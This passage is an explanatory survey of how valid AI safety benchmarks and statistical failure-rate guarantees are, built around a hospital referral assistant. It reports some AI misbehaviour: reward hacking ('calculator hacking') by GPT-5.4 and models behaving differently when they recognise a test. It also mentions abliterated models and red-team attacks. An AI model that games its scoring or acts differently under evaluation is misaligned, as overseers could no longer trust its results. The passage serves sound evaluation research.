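Stewart and colleagues tested whether a safety benchmark's results fit the pattern expected if a single property produced them. They chose harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or prohibited requests. Developers train models to do this, so it is a good candidate for a real and measurable trait.

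HELM Safety includes four datasets that might measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to study. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%. The researchers analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

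If harmful refusal is one trait, a single number for each model should be enough to predict which items it passes. The researchers tested this with item response theory, a standard method for analysing exams. One common form of it gives the probability that a model passes an item as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Because the formula includes item difficulty, differences in difficulty alone should not make one trait look like several. In a multidimensional version, each model has several abilities, such as one for direct requests and another for copyright.

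The researchers fitted both versions to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the other 20%. They repeated this with five different splits and scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a version assigns higher probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. The best single-ability version scored 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct, scenario and copyright items scored 0.258, and its score was lower on every split. These scores correspond to a typical probability of about 72% for the observed outcome with the single-ability version and about 77% with the other.

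The copyright items explain much of this. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training and little on whether it recognises a request as harmful. When they removed those items, separating direct requests from scenarios still helped on every split, but the improvement was only from 0.293 to 0.278. They do not claim that this smaller gap proves there are two distinct traits.

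The second test compared models by developer. If an item measures only harmful refusal, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model of equal ability should be equally likely to pass it. Thirteen items failed this check when the researchers matched models on a single ability score, but only one failed when they used separate scores for direct, scenario and copyright items. The number would fall if the single score mixed different behaviours. It could also fall if the separate scores absorbed real differences between the developers, because the researchers estimated each ability from the same items they were checking. This test is much weaker evidence than the first because it included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, many of them closely related.

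The mixture matters to anyone who chooses a model by its total score. Suppose a benchmark has 200 direct requests, 100 scenarios and 100 copyright items, which is roughly HarmBench's proportions. The first model fails 10 direct requests, 20 scenarios and 70 copyright items. The second fails 60, 35 and 5. Both score 75%, but the second complies with six times as many direct harmful requests. Almost everyone should choose the first, though a publisher worried about lawsuits might choose the second.

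### Separating the prompts from the grader

The audit used HELM's graders without testing them. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how much the grader matters. They split each of five harm benchmarks, whose categories all come from major AI providers' usage policies, into its prompts and its grader (the grading model with its instructions, scale and pass mark). They then scored every set of prompts with every grader, giving 25 combinations, only five of which were the published benchmarks.

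All 13 tested models were openly available. Four were standard chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, small by current standards. Three were "abliterated" versions, altered so that they no longer refuse, and six were other modified models, several of them adapted to a field such as finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five graders scored the same answer, so any difference between graders on a given set of prompts came from the grading.

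One of the five prompt sets comes from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. The table shows the share of answers to those prompts that each grader judged unsafe.

| Grader taken from | What makes an answer unsafe | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
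| HEx-PHI | It complies to a high degree with a request that breaks policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

A company could truthfully report that 97% or 12% of these answers were unsafe, depending on which grader it used. HarmEval's grader was more lenient than StrongREJECT's on the same answers, but the published scores suggest that it is much stricter. The average unsafe score is 0.57 on HarmEval's own benchmark and 0.21 on StrongREJECT's.

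Khan and Hadfield-Menell kept the prompts fixed and changed the grader, then did the reverse. For the median model, the unsafe rate had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across graders and 9.9 points across sets of prompts. Changing the grader had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. The experiment also cannot show which part of a grader causes the variation, such as the grading model or the pass mark.

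The rankings held at the extremes. One standard model, Gemma-2, was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more, with a finance model ranging across nine of the 13 places and Meditron3, a medical model, across six. A hospital would plausibly be choosing between these mid-ranked, specialised models, and a supplier could move its product up the list by choosing a favourable benchmark.

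Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that such rules often do not specify what makes an evaluation valid, so developers keep substantial discretion over prompts, graders and pass marks.

### Which harms the benchmarks agree on

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod table to check convergent and discriminant validity together. The traits are the properties being measured, and the methods are the tests used to measure them. Suppose benchmarks A and B each contain a set of fraud prompts and a set of privacy prompts. Evaluators rank the same models on each of the four sets, then calculate how well each pair of rankings agrees, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The results might be as follows.

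| | A: fraud | A: privacy | B: fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: privacy | 0.70 | | |
| B: fraud | 0.85 | 0.55 | |
| B: privacy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The two fraud rankings agree more closely (0.85) than the fraud and privacy rankings do within benchmark A (0.70) or benchmark B (0.72). This is evidence that both benchmarks measure something specific to fraud. The two privacy rankings hardly agree (0.30), so a model's place in a privacy ranking depends mainly on which benchmark produced it.

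Khan and Hadfield-Menell made this comparison for ten kinds of harm. Fraud passed most clearly, with an agreement of 0.84 between benchmarks, compared with 0.81 between fraud and other harms within a benchmark. Adult content, physical harm and economic harm also passed, by less than 0.01. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice fell short by less than 0.03. With only 13 models, these differences are too small to justify treating the first four as validated and the next three as not.

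The remaining three categories failed by a wide margin. Agreement between benchmarks was 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 within a benchmark. The researchers matched categories by name, so the "privacy" prompts in two benchmarks may cover quite different things, but most readers of a published score also have only the name to judge by.

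When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which graders disagreed most, they found many borderline cases. In one type, a user asks how data breaches expose private information. Some graders count any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others count only usable instructions. A hospital that cares about patients' privacy would have to choose between these standards before a privacy score could help it.

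### When the grader is wrong

A strict grader and a lenient one can both be right by their own definitions, but a grader can also misapply its own definition. In studies cited by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, Zhu and colleagues found that automated graders overestimated the success of attacks on models by a factor of three or four. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apology at the start of a response could by itself shift graders' preferences by up to 98%.

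Even a fairly good grader can distort a low failure rate. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful responses in 1,000, and the grader catches 90% of harmful responses but also flags 3% of harmless ones. It will flag about 18 harmful responses and 29 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.9%, because the grader still flags about 30 harmless responses. False alarms make up a larger share of the reported rate as the model becomes safer.

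Evaluators can correct for this if they know the grader's error rates. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate gives 1.74%, and dividing that by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate (0.90 − 0.03) gives the true 2%. To learn the error rates, people have to grade a sample of the responses by hand, and they have to grade new samples as models change. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend this continued checking because newer models produce longer explanations and more partial refusals than the models developers first used to check their graders.

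### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when benchmark items, or close copies of them, leak into a model's training data. The model may then learn to refuse those prompts without learning to refuse that kind of request. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because of this problem, and Bean and colleagues say it is likely even when developers act in good faith. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K than on the originals, probably because the originals had leaked. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark indirectly, by keeping whichever training methods raise its score.

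Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to keep some items secret and to mark the published files with a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. The hospital can keep its test items out of training data more easily than most benchmark makers, because no developer should have seen its referral letters.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together for it to distinguish between them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. The saturation rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and still 42.9% for those less than two years old.

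A model that fails a saturated safety benchmark has an obvious problem, but passing is weak evidence of safety. The models that passed 92% to 94% of items on three of HELM Safety's datasets passed only 67% on a fourth, HarmBench. Some of that gap comes from the copyright items, but a buyer who saw only the three high scores would still have had little idea of how the models did on HarmBench.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

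*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. These benchmarks lack discriminant validity, so a developer could train a larger model, do no safety work, and still announce progress on safety. A score that rises with capability cannot show whether safety work achieved anything, even though greater capability may make a model safer in some respects, such as by reducing its mistakes about drug doses.

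If all safety benchmarks measured general capability, they should rank models in much the same order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks do not rank models this consistently for privacy or political campaigning. They also cite a 2026 paper by David Gringras that found safety results barely carry over from one benchmark to another. The newer studies used different models and benchmarks from Ren and colleagues, so they do not refute the 2024 finding, but they suggest a second problem, that benchmarks with similar names may measure different things. A developer who reports a better safety score should also report the change in general capability and show that the improvement appears on other benchmarks.

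### Building better evaluations

Benchmark makers can fix many of these faults. Anthropic's November 2026 article on how to design, run and report safety evaluations starts by distinguishing them from capability tests. A safety evaluation measures how prone a model is to causing or contributing to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Its prompts can include innocent requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, which a set of only malicious requests would miss.

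A separate guide, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, sets out criteria for researchers seeking part of a $5 million grant programme. Several criteria directly address the kinds of validity. Evaluators should count both harmful compliance and needless refusal, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. They should write realistic conversations in which the risk escalates. They should also test the product the claim is about, so a claim about a consumer chatbot needs a test of the chatbot and not of the bare model that programmers use.

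The guide recommends checking graders against human experts, publishing the rate of agreement, and considering using a different model as the grader from the one under test. It suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. More items reduce sampling error but do not improve validity, and Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-designed dataset can have higher construct validity than a large one.

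Anthropic sells the kind of model that these tests judge, so it has an interest in how people define a good evaluation. But it advises researchers to release enough code and data for a third party to reproduce their results, which makes an evaluation easier to challenge. Khan and Hadfield-Menell would also have researchers release the full grading set-up and the results under other reasonable graders. In their own data, that would have shown both the 97% and the 12%.

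A different reply is to keep the tests but claim less for them. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask, as scientists do of any experiment, what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Batalis, a biochemist, gives the example of a model that can find errors evaluators added to published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why a real experiment failed, though the two abilities may overlap. On this view, a narrow result doesn't count against an evaluation, because further tests can cover what it left out.

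This approach is persuasive, but whoever makes the safety claim must then argue that the narrow results together support a broad conclusion. A company needs such a conclusion to decide whether to release a model, and the results don't establish it on their own.

### What a valid score adds to a safety claim

A valid score can support a statement such as "when asked for help with fraud in these 200 ways, version 3.1 gave usable help 2% of the time, according to a grader that agreed with human experts on 95% of cases". That statement can serve as a premise in a safety argument. If the evaluators keep the prompts, settings and grader the same, they can use the score to compare versions and notice when an update makes the model worse.

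Bad results usually support firmer conclusions than good ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. If a model fails at a dangerous task, the evaluators may not have found the prompt or tools that would have let it succeed. They therefore advise against relying on evaluations as the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe. Good results are also less reliable when a model can recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because it may then behave differently in use.

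Even a fully valid "medical safety" score would describe only the language model, so it cannot show that the hospital's assistant catches 95% of urgent referrals. The hospital can still save some work by using the score to rule out models that answer badly even on simple medical prompts, before two consultants read a thousand letters.

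## What passed tests and proofs guarantee about failure rates

The supplier ran the assistant on 10,000 old referral letters and saw no failures. Even if the test is valid and the grader is reliable, the hospital needs to work out how often the assistant could fail in use and still have produced that result. It can calculate this exactly if the tests are independent of one another, the grader notices every failure, future letters come from the same source as the test letters, and nobody writes letters to cause a failure. Each of these assumptions can be wrong, and some of the errors change the answer greatly.

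### The bound for a clean run

Suppose the assistant fails on a share *p* of letters. It handles one randomly drawn letter correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent letters with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* for any sizeable test. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

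| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 29,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The supplier's result is therefore compatible with 300 failures per million letters, though the true rate may be much lower or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the bound.

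If only 1,000 of the letters were urgent, the bound on missed urgent cases comes from those 1,000 and is 0.3%, or about one urgent patient in 330. A single failure among the 10,000 letters would raise the overall bound from 300 to about 470 failures per million letters.

Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than the supplier's test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 would have a 73.1% chance of producing no harmful responses to the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Reducing that chance below 5% requires more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites in the paper has 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a rate of one in 100.

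If a developer reports "0%" without the number of tests, readers cannot apply the formula. Even when a number is published, it may not be a count of independent tests, which the formula needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found two such cases in developers' reports. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, and an Anthropic figure counted tasks with 30 attempts allowed at each. Neither count can be used as *n*, the number of independent tests. Even a hundred attempts that reveal a good deal about one task may reveal very little about others.

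### Tests that resemble one another

Suppose the supplier's staff made the 10,000 letters by writing 100 templates and filling in each one 100 times with different names, ages and drugs. If the assistant misreads one letter, it will probably misread many of the others made from the same template.

Survey statisticians correct for this using the correlation between results from the same template, ρ. It is 0 if the result on one letter gives no information about the others, and 1 if all the letters from a template pass or fail together. With *m* letters per template, the effective number of independent tests is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If *m* is 100 and ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, and the 10,000 letters are equivalent to about 198 independent tests. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 1.5%, or up to 15,000 failures per million letters.

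This correction is approximate, because statisticians derived it for the variance of an average. A run with no failures also gives no estimate of ρ, since every result is the same. The supplier would have to estimate ρ from an earlier version that sometimes failed, or count only the 100 templates and accept a bound of about 3%. Ordinary error bars shrink to zero width when every test passes, so they don't help here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they can fail on clustered questions even after the usual adjustment.

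Language models fail in clusters. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each template. About 82% of one small OpenAI model's failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Testers who drew the fractions at random would still get a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but if they changed only the juggler's name and left the fraction at 1/2, they could run thousands of tests and miss most of the failures.

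Asking the same question repeatedly can also reveal failures that a single answer would miss, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. Drawing one random answer to each of many requests still gives a fair estimate of the failure rate per use, but it does not show that the model will refuse any particular request every time.

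### A grader that misses failures

If the grader catches only 80% of failures and raises no false alarms, the measured failure rate is 0.8*p*. After a clean run of *n* tests, 0.8*p* is below 3/*n*, so *p* is below 3.75/*n*. For 10,000 tests, this raises the bound by a quarter, from 300 to 375 per million. If the tests also came from the 100 templates, both corrections together raise the bound to about 19,000 per million.

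When a grader also raises false alarms, its results need the same correction as a benchmark score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies that correction to the pass mark instead of the reported rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate by combining a small expert-labelled set with a much larger machine-graded one.

The 80% is also an estimate. If it comes from the grader catching 40 of 50 known failures, the true share could plausibly be as low as 70%, which would put the bound at about 430 per million. Finding even 50 known failures is hard when failures are rare. If one letter in 3,000 fails, an expert who labels 500 would probably find none. The supplier could plant failures for the grader to find, but those may be easier to spot than real ones.

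### When use differs from the test

An untested group can raise the bound much more than these corrections do. Suppose 5% of the letters that arrive are handwritten and the test contained none. The assistant could fail on all of them, so the overall bound is a little over 5%, however many typed letters it passed. The supplier could lower the bound by assuming that handwriting makes no difference, but 10,000 passed tests on typed letters are no evidence for that.

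Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well past use predicts future use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers compared the rates with those the same graders found after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates.

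Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst GPT-5.4 prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way developers score a model. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though they were usually better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

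A factor of 21 would raise the supplier's 300 possible failures per million to 6,300. OpenAI had real conversations from the same product, which most evaluators don't have. The hospital similarly has its own letters, and it can keep the difference small by running the test on its own scanners and software.

The guarantee no longer holds when someone deliberately looks for inputs that make the assistant fail. If one wording in ten million fools the assistant, 10,000 random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. A patient who finds that wording can use it to make the assistant fail every time, so the failure rate depends on how well people search for such wordings.

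### The limit on testing for very low rates

Even when every assumption holds, establishing a very low failure rate can take more testing than is feasible. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined whether testing could show that software meets aviation's target of one failure per billion hours. They found that someone who has watched a program run without failure for some time, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

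Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour mission in a billion. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take about ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the tests passed before a fix to those passed after it.

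According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the electronics safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The referral assistant is easier to test than a flight computer because it handles separate letters, and a computer can process them much faster than they arrive. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. In their example, testing a system that receives one input a month would take only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Running three million letters through the assistant is also feasible. But if each of the two consultants spent two minutes on each letter, each would need 100,000 hours, or more than fifty working years, to decide which marks were right.

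Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their argument and described the same shift. Faster computers had made long tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up and the grader had become more important. They also said that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, and is not the fixed number they are commonly read as having set.

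### What driverless cars have shown

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release.

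Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but their calculation requires that there be no deaths, and Waymo's safety page groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury. The page reports 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of about 58.

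Waymo's three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles at 95% confidence, if crashes are independent and the rate is constant. The human benchmark of 0.21 is about seven times that bound. Waymo could show this difference because serious crashes are far more common than deaths and the reduction is very large. The data are strong statistical evidence about serious injuries, but not yet about deaths alone.

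The comparison has limits. Waymo chose the benchmarks and published the analysis. However, it adjusts for where its cars drive, uses peer-reviewed methods and provides data so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The benchmark leaves out motorways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The total also covers years of changing software, so it is better evidence about Waymo's fleet over that period than about the latest software.

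Waymo accumulated these miles largely by carrying passengers, so they do not contradict Kalra and Paddock. Someone had to decide that the cars were safe enough before the data existed. Waymo says it makes that decision with a safety case and later checks it against the crash data. The hospital could do something similar by having nurses read every letter for the first year and reducing their role only if the assistant's record justified it.

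### Starting from a prior belief

A confidence bound uses only the test results. In the Bayesian alternative, an assessor first states how probable each failure rate seems (the prior), then updates this with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally probable, 10,000 tests without a failure again give a bound of about 300 per million. But the assessor can now say that, given that prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

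An informed prior can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose engineers think a piece of software is equally likely to have no fault or to fail once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that it has no fault rises from 50% to 95%. If the alternative is instead a failure once in 100,000 uses, the same tests raise the probability only to about 51%, because software that fails so rarely would probably pass them too.

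Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian method but thought the limit on testing still applied. An assessor who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe that conclusion before testing. A good record with earlier products also gives only weak support for a claim about one failure in a billion. If a development method has met the requirement ten times out of ten, and nobody knew in advance how good the method was, there is still a 1/12 chance that it will miss the requirement the next time.

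Prior evidence still deserves some weight. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues objected to treating a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Developers take many precautions before putting a car on the road, so the group asked how much the driving adds to existing confidence in the car.

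That is a more realistic question, but the answer depends on the choice of prior, and a supplier has an interest in choosing an optimistic one. The supplier should therefore also report the ordinary confidence bound, so that the hospital can see how much of the final claim comes from the tests. If a claim passes only under the supplier's own prior, the dispute is about the evidence for that prior, and more failure-free tests of the same size won't settle it.

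### Extrapolating to rare failures

If evaluators measure how close a model came to failing on each test prompt, and not only whether it failed, they can use the near misses to estimate how often it will fail in a much larger number of uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually pass a single test, but it is riskier than one with a probability of one in a billion. The researchers converted each probability *q* into a score, −log(−log *q*), that rises as *q* rises. In theory, the highest scores increase roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted that line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small sample and extended it to a larger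 one.

In forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 prompts would be. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried for forecasting the riskiest prompt, the prediction was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A developer deciding which problem to work on first can accept a tenfold error, but a pass mark needs more precision. The method also assumes that the small sample and later use draw prompts from the same source, and it is sensitive to chance because it depends on only ten prompts.

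More recent methods make failures more frequent during the test, then correct the estimate for the increase. Angell and colleagues did this with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence gets a weight of one hundredth. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be inaccurate for another.

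Kim and colleagues applied the same principle to inputs, choosing more of the numbers that tended to cause mistakes. In the best case they needed 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling. They also found that two models with accuracies above 99.9% differed in failure rate by a factor of 2.4, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would have been too small to detect.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a rare event by dividing it into less rare steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and so on for four steps, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000. Evaluators can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample. The method requires only a model's prompts and answers, so the researchers could use it on GPT-5.4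 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they generated the prompts artificially and warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

These methods reduce the number of runs needed, which helps when runs are expensive. They don't show what kinds of letters the hospital will receive next year. For the assistant, they would be most useful for finding which features of a letter lead to mistakes, so that the consultants can focus on the letters that matter most.

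### Guarantees for every input in a set

When the set of possible inputs is small enough, testers can check every input. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem correctly. For multiplication, the horizon was about 20 for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and about 40 for one with 72 billion. Unlike average accuracy, the horizon covers every problem up to that size. But it depends on how testers word the question, and the paper cautions that problems within the horizon are not necessarily safe. It recommends testing several wordings and using the lowest horizon.

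Where a set is too large to check, developers can still certify that an answer is robust to small changes. A common method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into categories. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the most common answer has a probability *p* of more than one half, no change to the input smaller than the following radius can alter it:

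radius = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. In a greyscale image with brightness values between 0 and 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, which is within the radius. If a change of size 1.16 is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a small colour image, each value moves by only about 0.003, which is too little to see.

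The system has to estimate *p* from noisy copies of the input, so the zero-failure bound applies again. If all of 10,000 copies receive the same answer, *p* is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 1.7. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the radius rises only to about 2.0. The bound is more trustworthy here than in the supplier's test because the testers generate the noise themselves and can make the samples independent.

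The guarantee is that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If the assistant reads scanned pages as images, smoothing might certify that faint specks on the fax cannot change a mark from "routine" to "urgent", even though the patient is urgent. The guarantee can also cover changes that should alter the answer, such as deleting "no" from "no weight loss", which changes few pixels but may change the right mark. A mathematically convenient measure of how large a change is may not match the hospital's list of harmless changes. Adding more noise gives a larger certified radius but usually makes the classifier less accurate.

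### Formal verification

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs with one proof. Suppose part of a neural network calculates 2*x* − *y* and replaces any negative result with zero. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.5 and 1.1, so we know without testing that it never exceeds 1.2.

Verification tools carry such ranges through a whole network, or search systematically for an input that breaks the requirement. In a large network, the ranges often become too wide to prove anything useful, and a systematic search can take too long to finish. Researchers can therefore verify small networks and narrow properties much more easily than the full behaviour of a language model.

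Littlewood and Strigini identified two problems with proofs as evidence of safety. The first is that proofs can contain human or software errors, though better tools can greatly reduce these. The second and more fundamental is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

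Proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, because AI models can now write long machine-checked arguments that used to take specialists years. This helps the hospital with requirements that engineers can formalise. A supplier could prove that its software never drops a page of a fax, that every letter reaches a nurse's screen, and that the assistant cannot overrule the nurse's mark. It could not complete such a proof for the system that loses the second page of every fax. If the proof takes little work, the hospital has no good reason to accept a few thousand passed tests instead.

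A program can be proved correct against a wrong definition of "urgent". An AI could define an urgent letter as one that contains any of forty listed phrases, write a program that finds them, and prove the program correct. The proof would be valid, but the program would still miss a patient whose doctor described the symptoms in other words. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is deciding whether the formal requirement means what people want. Doctors would need to review that requirement, but a short formal definition is at least easier to review than a large program.

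Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" think proofs can guarantee much more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm. Supporters argue that such a proof can cover rare situations that tests would miss. They add that experts could inspect a world model and a specification far more easily than a neural network, and that AI could help write both.

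Sceptics doubt that anyone can write a sufficiently accurate world model for open-ended tasks, which is Littlewood and Strigini's second problem on a much larger scale. For the referral assistant, the model would have to describe how illnesses develop, how doctors write about them and what they leave out. Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact if its errors overstate the risk, and that many systems could share a well-tested one. But if the model overstated the risk too much, almost every letter would count as possibly urgent, and hospital staff would again have to read nearly all of them.

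The disagreement is mostly about how much of the world people can describe well enough for a proof to be useful. For a machine that must stop when a hand comes near, a model of distances and speeds may be good enough, and a proof could be better evidence than any feasible number of tests. In medicine, people can check the world model only by comparing it with real patients. That comparison uses a finite sample, so the guarantee can be no stronger than the statistical evidence for the model. If nobody finds an error in 10,000 patients, the model could still be wrong for 300 in every million.

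## What red-team findings and clean red-team results show

Statistical bounds on the assistant's failure rate no longer hold once somebody writes letters to fool it. To find out how easily it can be fooled, the hospital can hire a red team, people who search for inputs that make the system fail. Suppose the supplier claims that no choice of words can get a routine case marked urgent. One letter that gets a routine case marked urgent refutes the claim. If the team searches for a month and finds no such letter, the claim may still be false, because the team may have missed one.

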